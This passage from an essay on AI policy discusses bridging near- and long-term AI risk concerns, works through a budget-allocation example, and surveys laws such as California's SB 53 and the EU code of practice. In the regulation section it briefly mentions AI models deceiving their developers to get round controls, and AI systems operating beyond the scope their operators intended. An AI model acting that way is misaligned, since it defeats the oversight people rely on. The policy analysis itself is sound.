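Researchers on both sides have looked for work they could share. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that the separation between the two communities is a mistake. Their main reason was path dependence, meaning that decisions made now limit later choices. For example, if companies get used to releasing AI systems without outside inspection, inspection may be much harder to introduce once the systems are more powerful and more businesses depend on them. People concerned about the distant future therefore have a reason to care about today's rules, and people concerned about present harms can use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning.

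In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow a method from constitutional law called the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a measure and leave aside their reasons for wanting it. The method suits cases where a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute won't end soon. Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries with very different moral and religious traditions could support. For AI, they suggest joint work on military uses, disinformation, research that others could misuse, and technologies that manipulate people. Someone who wants limits on manipulation because companies already exploit their users could vote for the same law as someone who fears that a future government could use the same tools to make its values permanent.

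Stix and Maas support the proposal with historical cases. Scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited such defences. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled publicly, which turned their field into a caricature. These few selected cases illustrate how unity could help, but they are not enough to establish how often it does.

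Stix and Maas also describe three ways such an agreement can fail. It may break down when AI changes, because the two sides never settled what they would do in new circumstances. It may end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. Or it may be too vague to matter, as when everyone endorses "responsible AI" without having to change anything. They recommend tying agreements to specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

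Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggest using ordinary corporate risk management instead. A chemical company can prepare for a spill next month and for climate policies that might end its business in twenty years, and nobody on its board thinks one plan makes the other illegitimate. Sætra and Danaher would place AI risks on a grid by likelihood and impact, respond to each in proportion, and check that the responses fit together. A company can tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. People could therefore put extinction on the grid and still decide to tolerate the risk for now.

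Filling in a grid together would help people who disagree about likelihood, but a grid with only a few boxes hides how large their disagreement is. Estimates of 0.12 percent and 20 percent might both go into a box marked "unlikely", although they justify very different measures. The grid also won't satisfy critics whose objection is political, because they would see filling it in together as already conceding too much. Sætra and Danaher separate evaluating a risk from the politics of discussing it, and note that some critics see talk of existential risk as a way for powerful people to set the agenda. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", has said that the people behind such talk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms.

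### Dividing a fixed budget

The available measures determine how much the two sides have to disagree about spending. Suppose a government has $100 million a year for AI risks and can choose among three measures. The first is legal help for people wrongly denied benefits by automated systems, which helps only now. The second is research on controlling AI far more capable than today's, which helps only later. The third is inspecting what AI agents can access and requiring companies to report failures, which helps both now and later.

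Suppose also that the future catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and that spending the whole budget on one measure would have these effects:

| Measure | Present harm prevented | Share of the future risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Legal help | $200 million | none |
| Control research | none | 1% |
| Inspections | $120 million | 0.6% |

If the probability of catastrophe is 2 percent, the expected loss is $20 billion, and reducing it by 1 percent is worth $200 million. Research is then worth the same as legal help. Inspections are worth $240 million, half from present benefits and half from future ones.

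If every dollar does as much good as the one before, the whole budget should go to the best measure. The best measure is legal help if the probability is below about 1.3 percent, inspections if it is between 1.3 and 3 percent, and research if it is above 3 percent. A small change in the estimated probability can therefore shift the whole budget from one measure to another.

But most spending has diminishing returns, because people take the best opportunities first. Suppose it takes four times the money to do twice as much good. Total benefit is then greatest when the government divides the budget in proportion to the square of what each measure would achieve with all of it. At a probability of 2 percent, the proportions are 200² to 200² to 240², or 40,000 to 40,000 to 57,600. The last three columns show the best division in millions of dollars:

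| Probability of catastrophe | Constant returns | Legal help | Research | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | all to legal help | 74 | 0 | 26 |
| 1% | all to legal help | 49 | 12 | 39 |
| 2% | all to inspections | 29 | 29 | 42 |
| 4% | all to research | 12 | 49 | 39 |
| 10% | all to research | 3 | 64 | 33 |

If spending has diminishing returns, someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 4 percent both want to spend $39 million on inspections. They can approve that part of the budget without agreeing on the probability, which is the kind of agreement Stix and Maas have in mind. Even someone who thinks a catastrophe is impossible would spend $26 million on inspections.

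The best division also depends on what others already fund. If private foundations already spend $100 million on control research and the probability is 2 percent, the most valuable research already has funding. The government should then spend nothing on research and put about $41 million into legal help and $59 million into inspections. Large private spending on AI safety is therefore a reason for governments to spend more on present harms, even if they take the distant risk seriously.

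### Where a conflict remains

If the catastrophe is human extinction, the loss rises from $1 trillion to $8,000 trillion, the figure used in the earlier threshold calculation. If the probability is still 2 percent and research still removes 1 percent of the risk, the best division is about $74 million for research, $26 million for inspections and roughly one dollar for legal help. Loi and colleagues fear this result, and it doesn't require counting any future generations.

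One reply is that nobody knows whether $100 million of research would remove 1 percent of the risk of extinction. But legal help would be worth as much as the research only if the research removed as little as one part in 800,000 of that risk, so doubts about its effectiveness would have to be very strong to justify spending the money on present harms instead.

Another reply is that some spending shouldn't depend on the formula. People wrongly refused benefits by a faulty system have a right to a remedy, and a government doesn't close its courts because flood defences would save more money. The government could reserve $30 million for such duties and divide the remaining $70 million by expected benefit. This seems the better answer, though people would still argue about how much to reserve, and expected value can't settle that.

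Some conflicts would remain even with an unlimited budget, because a measure that reduces one risk can increase another. If a government stops companies from publishing the inner workings of powerful models, fewer people can remove the models' safeguards, but independent researchers also lose a way to examine the models for bias. If it allows only a few licensed companies to build such models, it can supervise them more easily, but the market becomes more concentrated, as Lazar and colleagues feared. Calls for cooperation don't resolve these cases, because people still have to decide which danger matters more.

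### From the 2016 report to current rules

Governments have changed how they divide their attention between present and distant risks. The White House report of October 2016 gave long-term concerns little weight in current policy and predicted that general AI was at least decades away. It argued that the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified, and that the best way to prepare for more speculative problems was to deal with existing ones in security, privacy and safety. It supported research on longer-term challenges but, as a policy report, placed no obligations on companies.

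In the budget example, this means relying mostly on measures like inspections, which is sensible when the probability seems low. It becomes less sensible as the estimate rises, because measures that help only later deserve a growing share of the budget, and the two sets of policies are no longer almost the same.

California's Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, names loss of control as one of the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models must identify, respond to and report, as Stix and colleagues note. The law took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it gives developers 15 days to report an incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and can face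 fines of up to $1 million per violation.

The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, which is narrower than the name suggests. The Hugging Face attack would probably not have qualified under that clause, since nobody was hurt. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 defines loss of control much more broadly, and includes an AI system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of such a loss of control.

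The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats loss of control as a systemic risk. Companies that sign the code agree to assess and reduce this risk before they release a model covered by the rules on systemic risk, even if no harm has occurred, and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires developers of such models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and following the code is one way to show that they comply. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

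California and the EU have both regulated present harms as well as loss of control. Two weeks after signing Senate Bill 53, Newsom signed a law requiring safeguards for companion chatbots, including protections for children. The AI Act also regulates AI used in hiring, credit and policing. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed postponing those rules by up to 16 months, while the duties covering loss of control kept their original date. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed to comply with the postponed rules were not ready.
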